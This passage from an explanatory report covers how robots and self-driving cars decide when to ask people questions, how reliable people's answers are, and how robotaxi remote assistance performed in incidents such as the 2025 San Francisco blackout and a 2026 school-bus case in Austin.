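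Myers and colleagues told the volunteers to express consistent preferences. That instruction makes the results easier to measure but removes one of the difficulties of real use. A volunteer at a computer also risks nothing by answering badly, and has no luggage, children or phone calls to attend to.

### The physical arm

Myers and colleagues also ran their method on a Fetch, a commercial robot with one arm. Using policies from the simulator, the robot pushed a cup to a square of tape on a table.

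A simulated expert that knew the goal, rather than a person, answered the questions, according to Myers and colleagues' project page. They also report success only for starting positions from which the method had already succeeded in simulation, and the arm followed waypoints that the simulator had generated. The demonstration therefore shows that a real arm can carry out the movements, but it doesn't establish the arm's general success rate or whether a person could tell by looking which of two proposed pushes was better.

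### Asking when progress stalls

EVOI looks ahead to the next action. A robot can also look back at how its training has been going and ask for help when it stops improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method of this kind called SPARQ. The robot asks if two conditions hold:

1. Its performance has fallen by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps.
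2. It has questions left in its budget, and enough time has passed since the last one.

The robot's performance is measured by the reward it collects or its distance from the goal. If performance doesn't improve within a time the designer chooses, the robot asks a helper for the next action and adds the result to its training data. In Muraleedharan and Anamika's tests, the helper was a program. They suggest waiting between one and two typical episodes for an improvement, and pausing between questions so that the total number of questions stays near the budget.

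The SPARQ experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. After 50,000 training steps, the arm succeeded in 61% of attempts without help and in every attempt with help, whether it used SPARQ, asked at random or always asked. Always asking used 26.6% of the budget and SPARQ used 13.2%, but asking at random used only 12.6%. SPARQ also had the lowest return of the three after subtracting the penalty for asking (192.4, compared with 196.6 for asking at random and 198.4 for always asking).

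Muraleedharan and Anamika acknowledge that asking at random did as well as SPARQ, and explain that they kept the task simple on purpose. The arm saw only the cube's position and had to output a position to reach for, so a question was about equally helpful whenever it came. Even the arm that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that most attempts lasted one or two steps, too few for the timing of questions to matter much. They argue that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly and should do better on harder tasks, but they tested it on only one task. They call for tests with several random starting points and on real robots.

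SPARQ and EVOI detect different problems. If an arm keeps dropping a cup because it hasn't learned to grip, knowing its owner's preferences wouldn't help, so the EVOI of a preference question is zero. SPARQ would detect that the arm had stopped improving and trigger a request for help. But SPARQ can only measure progress towards a goal that someone has already specified. If a car's reward was designed for patient passengers, the car may wait behind every lorry and still have a perfect training record, and SPARQ would not detect a problem even with a hurried passenger on board.

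SPARQ's budget and enforced pause would be easy to add to either of the other methods. The pause would have prevented most of the repeated questions from the uncertainty trigger. It is less useful with EVOI, where it could block a more valuable question. For example, if the car asks about a minor lane change just before the motorway splits, a fixed pause would stop it from asking about the split. Raising c for a short time after each question would discourage rapid interruptions but still allow an important one.

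## Making questions answerable, and planning for late or wrong answers

A question is less useful when people answer it unreliably. How reliably they answer depends partly on who they are and partly on what the question requires them to judge, and a designer can change only the latter.

### Five forms of question

| Form | Example | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two next actions | "Overtake or slow down?" | What will follow from each action |
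| Two whole trajectories | Two clips of an arm carrying a cup | Which clip was better overall |
| A yes-or-no fact | "Do you have a flight to catch?" | One thing they already know |
| A choice of features | "Which mattered more, speed or distance?" | Their own reasons |
| A comparison in words | "Stay further from the stove" | What to change in a single clip |

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that cognitive load and perceived usability differ significantly between ways of teaching a machine. In 2012, Cakmak and Thomaz compared three kinds of robot question: requests for a label, questions about a feature, and requests for a demonstration. Demonstrations take the most physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared two groups of 12 people. Those who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while those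 who answered preference queries rated it at 3.8. The difference in overall workload (24.2 versus 17.4) could have been due to chance.

A yes-or-no question about a fact is easy to answer because the person doesn't have to predict anything, but the robot then has to infer the preference from the answer. In the overtaking example, suppose 80% of hurried passengers and 10% of patient ones have a flight to catch, and everyone answers truthfully. Asking about the flight is then worth 2 points, compared with 2.79 for asking about overtaking directly. Asking about the flight may still be better before the car sets off, when nobody knows what will be on the road.

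People can also give more detail than a choice between two options. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), they answered on a scale. The reward learned from ten scale questions predicted their later answers better than the reward learned from ten choice questions. However, the later answers were also on a scale, which may have favoured the scale method. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds a question about features to each comparison. Its participants, who had all been driving for at least a year, were comfortable with these questions even with little technical background. Such questions work only for features that a person can name.

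Some comparisons are hard to answer in any format. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) deals with this by choosing questions that people can answer easily, offering "About Equal" as an answer, and stopping when further questions aren't worth the effort. It selects questions by their information gain, which is high only if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be fairly sure of it.

### Why lane changes are easier to compare than joint movements

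A passenger knows what "move right" means, can see the lane, and will feel the result within seconds. Each of the car's five actions has an ordinary name.

A robot arm's next action might be to turn the shoulder by 1.2 degrees and the elbow by 0.8. To compare it with another action, a person would have to work out where each would leave the hand and which position would make the rest of the job easier. The two actions also differ little in value, because the arm can correct a poor movement at the next step. Suppose a poor step loses 0.02 points. With β = 10, the value that Myers and colleagues used, a person has a 55% chance of picking the better step under the response model. If each option is instead a sequence of ten steps and the losses add up to 0.2 points, the chance rises to 88%.

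Myers and colleagues allow for short sequences of this kind and suggest showing both options in a simulator when actions are hard to interpret. Watching two previews takes longer than reading two words on a screen.

### Telling people what to look at

A person who compares two trajectories may overlook the feature that the robot most needs to learn about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, whose response model has a separate β for each feature, Merker and colleagues address this in five steps:

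1. The person demonstrates the task, for instance carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person.
2. The robot sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those that they taught poorly, and those that don't matter. It detects poor teaching from variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies irrelevant features.
3. It builds a prior that keeps what it learned about the first group, assumes nothing about the second, and puts the weights of the third close to zero.
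4. It asks the question with the highest information gain. Because of the prior, this is usually about two trajectories that differ in a poorly taught feature, such as the distance between the mug and the other person.
5. It names that feature and asks the person to focus on it, then sets β to zero for all the others.

In simulation, the new prior alone improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two poorly taught features.

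Merker and colleagues then tested the prior and the explanations with 12 people, who answered ten questions on each of two tasks in every condition. Both significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, but people didn't rank the methods that used them significantly higher. The researchers supplied the correct sorting of features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find the gaps itself.

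Directing a person's attention to one feature can eventually make the robot perform worse. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.

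### Answers in words

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second trajectory with a comment. A person watches an arm reach for a spoon and types something like "move farther from the stove". Two neural networks, one for trajectories and one for sentences, convert the trajectory and the comment into lists of numbers of the same length. The sum of the two lists describes an imagined trajectory with the requested change, and the robot treats the comment as a preference for that trajectory over the one it showed. The method also assumes that the person mentioned the most important change, so it treats the comment as a preference for the imagined trajectory over those that other comments would have produced.

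Ten people taught a real arm using both comparisons and comments, with 20 questions each. On average they took 11.3% less time per question with comments, even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Comment times also varied more, since some people wrote long sentences. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments. People rated the resulting behaviour significantly higher when they had taught the arm with comments.

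Saving this time takes a lot of preparation. The networks learned from 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about one kitchen scene, and they can't be relied on for objects that weren't in it. A passenger behind a slow car can probably still answer faster with two buttons, because there is no clip to watch.

### What the robot does while it waits

Myers and colleagues assume that the person answers as soon as the robot asks. Suppose instead that the passenger needs some time, and that every second there is a 10% chance that another vehicle fills the gap in the right-hand lane. Once the gap has closed, the car has to stay where it is whatever the passenger wants. The question is therefore worth 2.79 × 0.9ᵗ if the answer takes t seconds:

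| Delay | Chance that the gap is still open | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.79 |
| 5 seconds | 59% | 1.65 |
| 10 seconds | 35% | 0.97 |
| 20 seconds | 12% | 0.34 |

With an asking threshold of 1, the car should ask only if it expects an answer in just under ten seconds or less.

The car could also ask earlier. Myers and colleagues propose training a dynamics model and using it to predict the EVOI of questions several steps ahead, which would give people longer to answer. But the prediction may be wrong. If there is a 60% chance that the car will face the overtaking decision, an early question is worth 0.6 × 2.79, or 1.67. Asking early is better than asking on the spot only if the passenger takes more than about five seconds to answer.

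Until the answer arrives, the robot can continue, slow down or stop. Continuing makes sense if it leaves both options open. Here the car can follow the slow vehicle and still overtake later. If its default were to overtake, it would do so before the passenger could answer, so it should wait a few seconds first.

Slowing down gives a person more time to answer. A car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches a junction 300 metres away in 10 seconds, but at 20 metres per second it takes 15, which gives the passenger five more seconds, though traffic behind has to slow down too. Stopping gives the person as long as they need, if standing still is safe. An arm holding a cup over a table can usually pause safely, but a car in a motorway lane can't. A driverless taxi that needs advice from a remote operator also has to choose between slowing down and stopping, and the communication delay adds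 to the wait.

The designer also has to decide how to use a late answer. The belief update treats each answer as a response to the situation in which the robot asked. "Overtake" is therefore still evidence that the passenger is in a hurry, even after the gap has closed, and the car should update its belief without starting the manoeuvre. But a passenger who looks up, sees the gap closing and presses "wait" is responding to a different situation, and the car would wrongly infer that they are patient. Removing the question from the screen once it expires reduces this risk.

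If the passenger doesn't answer, the simplest policy is to leave the car's belief unchanged, since the passenger could be indifferent or just busy on the phone. The car then needs to record that it asked. Otherwise, the question's EVOI stays as high as before, and the car asks again at the next step.

Sometimes the robot causes the delay. In the user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. In the overtaking example, the gap would have less than a 1% chance of staying open that long.

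### Careless answers and consistent mistakes

The less reliable the robot expects an answer to be, the less that answer changes its belief. Suppose a car is 90% sure that its passenger is patient. If the passenger says "overtake" and β is 0.5, the probability that they are in a hurry rises from 10% to 86%, and the car overtakes. If β is 0.1, it rises only to 19%, and the car waits.

A designer can measure β by giving people a known goal and counting how often their answers fit it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes such a study. Each participant received five known reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. Participants gave the demonstrations under time pressure, because the game ran at six steps per second and the agent kept sliding if they did nothing. For mid-run questions, the calibration should include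 the deadline people will face in use, since a β measured without one may be too high.

Asking repeatedly usually reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of consistent ones. If each answer is right 88% of the time, with mistakes occurring at random, and the car asks five times in similar situations, the chance that most of the answers are wrong is only 1.4%. But suppose a hurried passenger thinks that "move right" means leaving the motorway, and rejects it every time. The response model treats the five rejections as independent evidence, and the odds that the passenger is patient reach more than 20,000 to 1. Lowering β would slow this down, but further rejections would still make the car more confident that the passenger is patient. A question in another form, such as "Do you want to get there sooner?", is more likely to expose the misunderstanding.

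People's answers can also differ consistently from a reward function because the function is incomplete. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues compared human preferences with the reward function in two datasets about a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The preferences contradicted the function 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random answers would contradict it about half the time. Unless the samples were small, a rate of 60% suggests that people were judging something other than what the function rewards, though Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise.

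In *Residual Reward Models*, for example, the interface showed each clip's score under the true reward, yet for some pairs most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. Discarding those answers as errors would have removed the information that preference learning is supposed to collect.

### Asking again, or asking someone else

Repeating a question is a weak check if the person remembers their first answer. Swapping the order of the options makes the check slightly stronger. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this with a language model in place of a person. The model compared written descriptions of robot trajectories, and 58.2% of its answers matched the true reward. When the researchers asked about each pair in both orders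 and discarded pairs with inconsistent answers, the figure rose to 64.8%. Discarding those pairs worked better than counting them as ties.

Many of these pairs showed two failed attempts, neither clearly closer to the goal. A person would struggle to choose between them too, so avoiding such questions is better than asking them twice. People may also be less sensitive to the order of the two attempts than the language model was, and a second question during a run doubles the interruption.

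A second person can provide a more independent check. If two people are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 79% of cases, and when they agree they are right 98% of the time. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if both see the same misleading camera image. In the 21% of cases where they disagree, the robot needs a cautious default or a third opinion. The robot also always has to wait for the slower of the two answers. A second person can confirm facts such as a lane closure, but can't confirm that the passenger is in a hurry.

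Fatigue can make answers less reliable as a session goes on, and a designer can model this by lowering β. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the overtaking question is no longer worth asking at a threshold of 1. Asking the same few calibration questions near the start and end of a session would show whether answers become less reliable. The form of a question also affects how tiring it is. In the study by Hirota and colleagues, people had to watch 40 trajectories to make 20 comparisons, but only 20 to give 20 comments.

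### Simulated people who make mistakes

Researchers usually test preference methods on simulated teachers first, since a program can answer thousands of questions and the true reward is known. Early tests mostly used teachers that never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a more realistic one, which handles each pair of clips as follows:

1. If both clips score below a threshold, it skips the question.
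2. If their scores are nearly equal, it answers that they are equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks one using the response model. It can give more weight to the end of each clip, as a person with a short memory might. In the short-sighted setting, a moment ten steps before the end counts for 35% as much as the last one.
4. With a fixed probability, it gives the opposite answer by mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* and an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues with teachers that each had one flaw. Both methods often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, even if only 10% of the time. Letting the teacher skip questions or declare ties did not cause similar harm, and on a difficult task with a four-legged robot it led to better results than a perfect teacher that always chose. This is a good reason to offer people a "can't tell" button, although a robot that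 gets this answer during a run has to act on the belief it already has.

Because real people have several flaws at once, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) combines all five kinds of imperfection, adapted to a teacher that judges one clip at a time. Its harsher setting lowers β from 1 to 0.5 and raises the rate of mistakes from 10% to 20%.

In *B-Pref*, accidental mistakes are equally likely on every question that the teacher answers with a choice. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) made the chance of a mistake depend on what the clips show. It tested the effect on RIME, a method that filters out or reverses answers that strongly contradict its reward model.

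Wrong answers about similar clips often did little harm, because the clips had similar rewards. When 40% of the answers were wrong, a simulated walking robot scored 360 if the mistakes were about similar clips and 120 if they were random. Mistakes did far more harm when the clips were similar and the reward model was also unsure about them. With 40% wrong answers, a running robot scored 309 if the mistakes were random and almost zero if they were of this kind. RIME had little chance of detecting these mistakes, because the reward model had no firm prediction for them to contradict.

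These are averages of five training runs whose results varied widely, and no people took part. Li and colleagues call for user studies to find out how often non-experts make such mistakes. If people do make them, active querying is a problem, because choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions also selects the pairs where mistakes do the most damage.

The teachers in *B-Pref* and in the work of Li and colleagues also answer instantly. To test mid-run questions, a designer has to delay the answers, leave some questions unanswered, and let the scene keep changing in the meantime. Some delays should be long, because an average of four seconds could include an occasional wait of thirty.

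### A fair test with real people

Myers and colleagues compared only methods that ask during a run, while Merker and colleagues and Hirota and colleagues compared only methods that ask outside one. None of these studies shows which kind of method makes better use of a person's time.

A direct test should give both approaches the same number of human minutes, not the same number of questions. In 20 minutes, a person could compare about 300 pairs of clips at 4 seconds each, but answer only 60 mid-run questions at 20 seconds each. The test could go like this:

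1. Engineers train one set of policies, which all participants use.
2. Each participant answers calibration questions about known goals, including some with a deadline.
3. In one condition, the participant spends 20 minutes answering questions during drives. In another, they spend 20 minutes comparing clips, and engineers then retrain the policy. In a third, the car asks nothing.
4. The researchers score every drive, including those before retraining, and the participants rate the drives without knowing which method produced them.

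The third condition measures what the original policies achieve without any answers. Scoring every drive matters because mid-run answers should help most on the first few drives and retraining should help most on later ones, so scoring only the last drive would favour retraining.

The 20 minutes should include reading, watching, skipped questions and any time a paid operator spends on standby. The researchers have to record this time as they go. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), one expert answered questions at intervals while four policies trained in parallel, which made it impossible to fully separate answering time from training time. That study did count skipped questions towards the total.

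Outside the calibration, nobody knows a participant's true reward function. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* worked around this by computing the best trajectory under each of two learned rewards in ten new environments and asking participants which they preferred. The same method would work for comparing a policy that learned during the run with one that learned between runs.

Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real arm carrying out arbitrary trajectories is dangerous, and a safety filter would hide the behaviour that people reject. Clips can include a near miss, but a question during a real drive shouldn't offer one as an option. The test drives should therefore take place in a simulator and include situations where a policy that has never learned what people reject could do something dangerous.

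If each participant tries both ways of asking, researchers need about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Myers and colleagues had 22 participants, Merker and colleagues had 12, and Hirota and colleagues had 10 in each of their studies.

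## Driving: what remote assistance shows

Robotaxi companies already use mid-run questions on public roads. When a car can't work out how to proceed, it sends a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent, and acts on the reply during the same trip. Companies call this *remote assistance*. The person gives advice, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. Robotaxi agents share a fleet, unlike the volunteers in the simulated driving study by Myers and colleagues, who had only one car to attend to, so the companies also have to deal with queues.

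### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has published the fullest account of the procedure. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), it goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something that it can't interpret confidently and sends a question to an agent.
2. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened a moment earlier.
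3. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.
4. The car compares this advice with its own information and decides whether to follow it.

Waymo gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the car asks which lane the cones are meant to close. The car keeps reassessing the scene while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem without help. If it can't find a safe way forward even with advice, it stops, and a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

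Agents do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car contacts them, and the car can reject their suggestions, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This arrangement is robot-gated. A separate response team in the United States handles crashes, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). These directions were closer to an instruction than to an answer to a question.

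Koopman (2026) disputes the distinction between advice and control, arguing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car isn't really in autonomous mode while it is requesting remote help.

Most of these questions concern facts, such as which lane the cones close, or permission, such as confirmation before the car crosses a junction. The lane question has the same right answer for every passenger. An agent in Michigan cannot know whether the passenger would rather overtake or wait. Remote assistance is therefore good evidence about mid-run querying, including its staffing, delays and wrong answers, but it is not evidence about how well a car can learn preferences.

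### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that made over 400,000 trips a week. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Other figures come from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies that month. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published on 31 March, lists how long a signal takes to travel one way between a vehicle and an agent. A dash means the report has no figure.

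| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The limit for assistance is probably much higher, because the car does its own braking and steering. Even with agents abroad, the signal takes about half a second to go there and back, which is far less time than a person needs to look at the scene and understand it.

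The time from the car's request until a person starts to deal with it would be a more useful number. Markey asked for this too. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the self-driving truck company Aurora, gives no figure. It explains that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That is a sensible design, but the public still doesn't know how long vehicles usually wait.

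All seven companies also refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Outsiders need that figure to judge whether a company has enough agents. The omission matters most for Tesla, whose agents can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

### How many questions 70 people can answer

Suppose an answer takes 20 seconds, as assumed earlier for a mid-run question. Each agent can then handle three questions a minute, and 70 agents can handle 210. For 3,000 vehicles, that is one question per vehicle every 14 minutes.

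Waymo's weekly totals average out to about 40 trips a minute, so the agents could answer about five questions per trip. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all 70 agents answer questions for their whole shift, and some of them are on the crash response team.

A group this large copes well with ordinary fluctuations. If requests arrive at random at 90% of capacity, or 189 a minute, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a second. At 207 a minute, the average wait is still about 17 seconds. But at 250 a minute, the queue grows by 40 requests every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits almost two minutes. A company could therefore answer requests quickly for months and see no sign of trouble until demand exceeds capacity.

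The formula also assumes that cars request help independently of one another. This is reasonable for roadworks on different streets, but not for an event that makes every car in a city request help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots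 in waves.

City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). That would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the count may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders handled at least two of these. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

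Waymo apologised at the hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers both to cars and to first responders calling its hotline. In one case the city had waited almost an hour for a response.

The total number of questions doesn't explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had prompted one, 70 agents could have answered them in 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. Either the requests came very close together, or they took much longer than 20 seconds, or many of the agents were busy with something else. (The February staffing figure may also not hold for December.)

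Bunched requests could stall a fleet. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,500 cars are driving in the affected area, each reaches a dark signal every two minutes, and each asks every time. The agents can release only 210 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes and spends five of those minutes waiting. If the cars asked at only one signal in five, there would be at most 150 requests a minute and hardly any queue. So a modest change in how readily cars ask can prevent gridlock.

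The order of the answers matters too. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that can't move because the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

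Smith is also concerned about what a car does while it waits. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably isn't level 4, the industry's category for vehicles that can reach safety without a person's help. Aurora's truck is designed to avoid this problem by pulling off the freeway if nobody answers. A car in the middle of a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over, so it would have to decide before entering.

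Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority. But its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, when the company would expand its capacity, or how many operators it has per vehicle. (The figures it had published two weeks earlier work out at about one agent for every 43 vehicles.)

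Telling the cars about the power cut is a good remedy because they were all uncertain for the same reason. One person can confirm that a district has lost power, so the cars don't have to ask thousands of separate questions. But a mistake in a shared answer would reach every car at once.

A designer could also raise the asking threshold, c, as the queue grows, since each question to a shared agent delays the others. If 400 cars are waiting, a 20-second question that goes to the front of the queue delays each of them by about 0.3 seconds, or nearly two minutes in total. With a higher threshold, a car would cross an empty dark junction by itself, leaving the agents free to help a car that is blocking an ambulance. But this removes a safety check, and Waymo hasn't published how often an agent's refusal prevented a mistake.

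### A wrong answer in Austin

During the blackout, answers came late. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, an agent answered while the car was waiting, but the answer was wrong. The account below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in Texas had to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car went past. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the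 stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Waymo has not publicly explained the wrong answer. School Bus Fleet reports that after the preliminary findings, a spokesperson said the company appreciated the NTSB's work and would continue to cooperate. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer had said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, had caused no collisions in the events under investigation, and did better than human drivers. That comparison doesn't help explain why a car that had correctly stopped moved off again, although human drivers do commit most of the violations in Austin and five of them passed this bus.

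All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection. Both seem unlikely because the agent was in Michigan and the licensing concern is about staff abroad, but the NTSB has not ruled out either.

A more basic difficulty with relying on the car to reject bad advice is that it requests help when its own evidence is inconclusive, so it often has little evidence to check the answer against. It can reject a path that runs into a wall it has detected, but a wrong "No" is harder to reject when the car can't determine whether the signals are active.

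The car can require more evidence before it takes the riskier action. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still 2%. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance is below about 0.1%. One "No" is far from enough, but two would reduce the chance to 0.04% if the agents' mistakes were unrelated. A single "Yes" is enough to keep the car where it is, because a mistaken "Yes" causes only a short wait.

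The wording of the question may have contributed as well. It combined two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the car had asked about the bus and the signals separately, it could have compared each answer with what its cameras showed. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent was looking at or why the agent answered "No".

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes it to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other vehicles will do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour. It updated all 3,067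 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. The filing doesn't attribute any of these events to a wrong answer from an agent.

The update didn't end the violations. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. The agency will examine what caused the incidents and whether the update was adequate. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause. Austin is one documented case of a wrong answer, and nobody outside Waymo can say how common such cases are.

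### The freeway restrictions of November 2026

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, and another had tried to get around a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and, on 19 November, filed two recalls.

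One recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. The other follows a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives these causes as Waymo stated them, and they concern the driving software. Neither this article nor Engadget's mentions remote assistance. So there is no public evidence that an agent's answer, or a delay in answering, played any part, but the published details are too brief to rule it out.

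If these cars didn't ask for help, adding agents would not have prevented the incidents. When a car misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to send a question, just as the car with the skewed prior in an earlier example never asked its hurried passengers anything. The fix has to come from the batch cycle. Waymo has suspended freeway trips while it works on new software, and it finished updating its cars for the officer problem on 6 November. Waymo had already recalled its cars over freeway construction zones once in 2026 and resumed freeway service in the summer, but that round of the cycle was not enough.

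### What passengers want from a drive

Preferences about speed, following distance and lane changes differ from the questions that agents answer because they come up on every trip, the passenger is the authority on them, and they usually change slowly. A car can learn most of them between trips, when nobody is waiting.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings of how people drive. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits, then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 situations in CARLA, a driving simulator. The situations included overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

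Training has two main stages. In the first, one neural network converts each driver's questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for short stretches of driving. The researchers train both networks so that the two lists are similar if they belong to the same person and different if they don't. The questionnaire's list then represents the driver's style, much as a task vector would. In the second stage, they take a model that can already drive and fine-tune it, with this list as input, to make small corrections to speed and steering that bring its driving closer to what that person did.

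The model also accepts instructions such as "I'm in a rush". To train it to follow them, a language model proposed different weights for safety, efficiency and comfort in each situation, experts reviewed the weights, and the driving model trained on the resulting rewards. All of this happens before the trip, so an instruction takes effect without retraining. The car doesn't ask for instructions, so the passenger has to volunteer them.

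On a standard set of simulated routes, the instructions had these effects:

| Instruction | Average speed | Efficiency score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7.72 m/s | 281.56 | 67.36% |
| Neutral | 6.34 m/s | 244.98 | 70.95% |
| Conservative | 6.18 m/s | 237.06 | 71.56% |

The efficiency score was about 19% higher with aggressive instructions than with conservative ones. With StyleDrive, an earlier method that gives the policy one of three fixed styles, the difference was 6%. But the car completed fewer routes with aggressive instructions, partly by design, since they let it accept a shorter time to collision. In emergency-braking situations, an aggressive instruction lowered the overall driving score from 95 to 84 for one driver whose usual style was already fast, while the other three drivers lost between one and two points. In a commercial service, a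 passenger's hurry shouldn't reduce the safety margin for people outside the car, so a designer would have to fix that margin and let preferences change the driving only in ways that preserve it.

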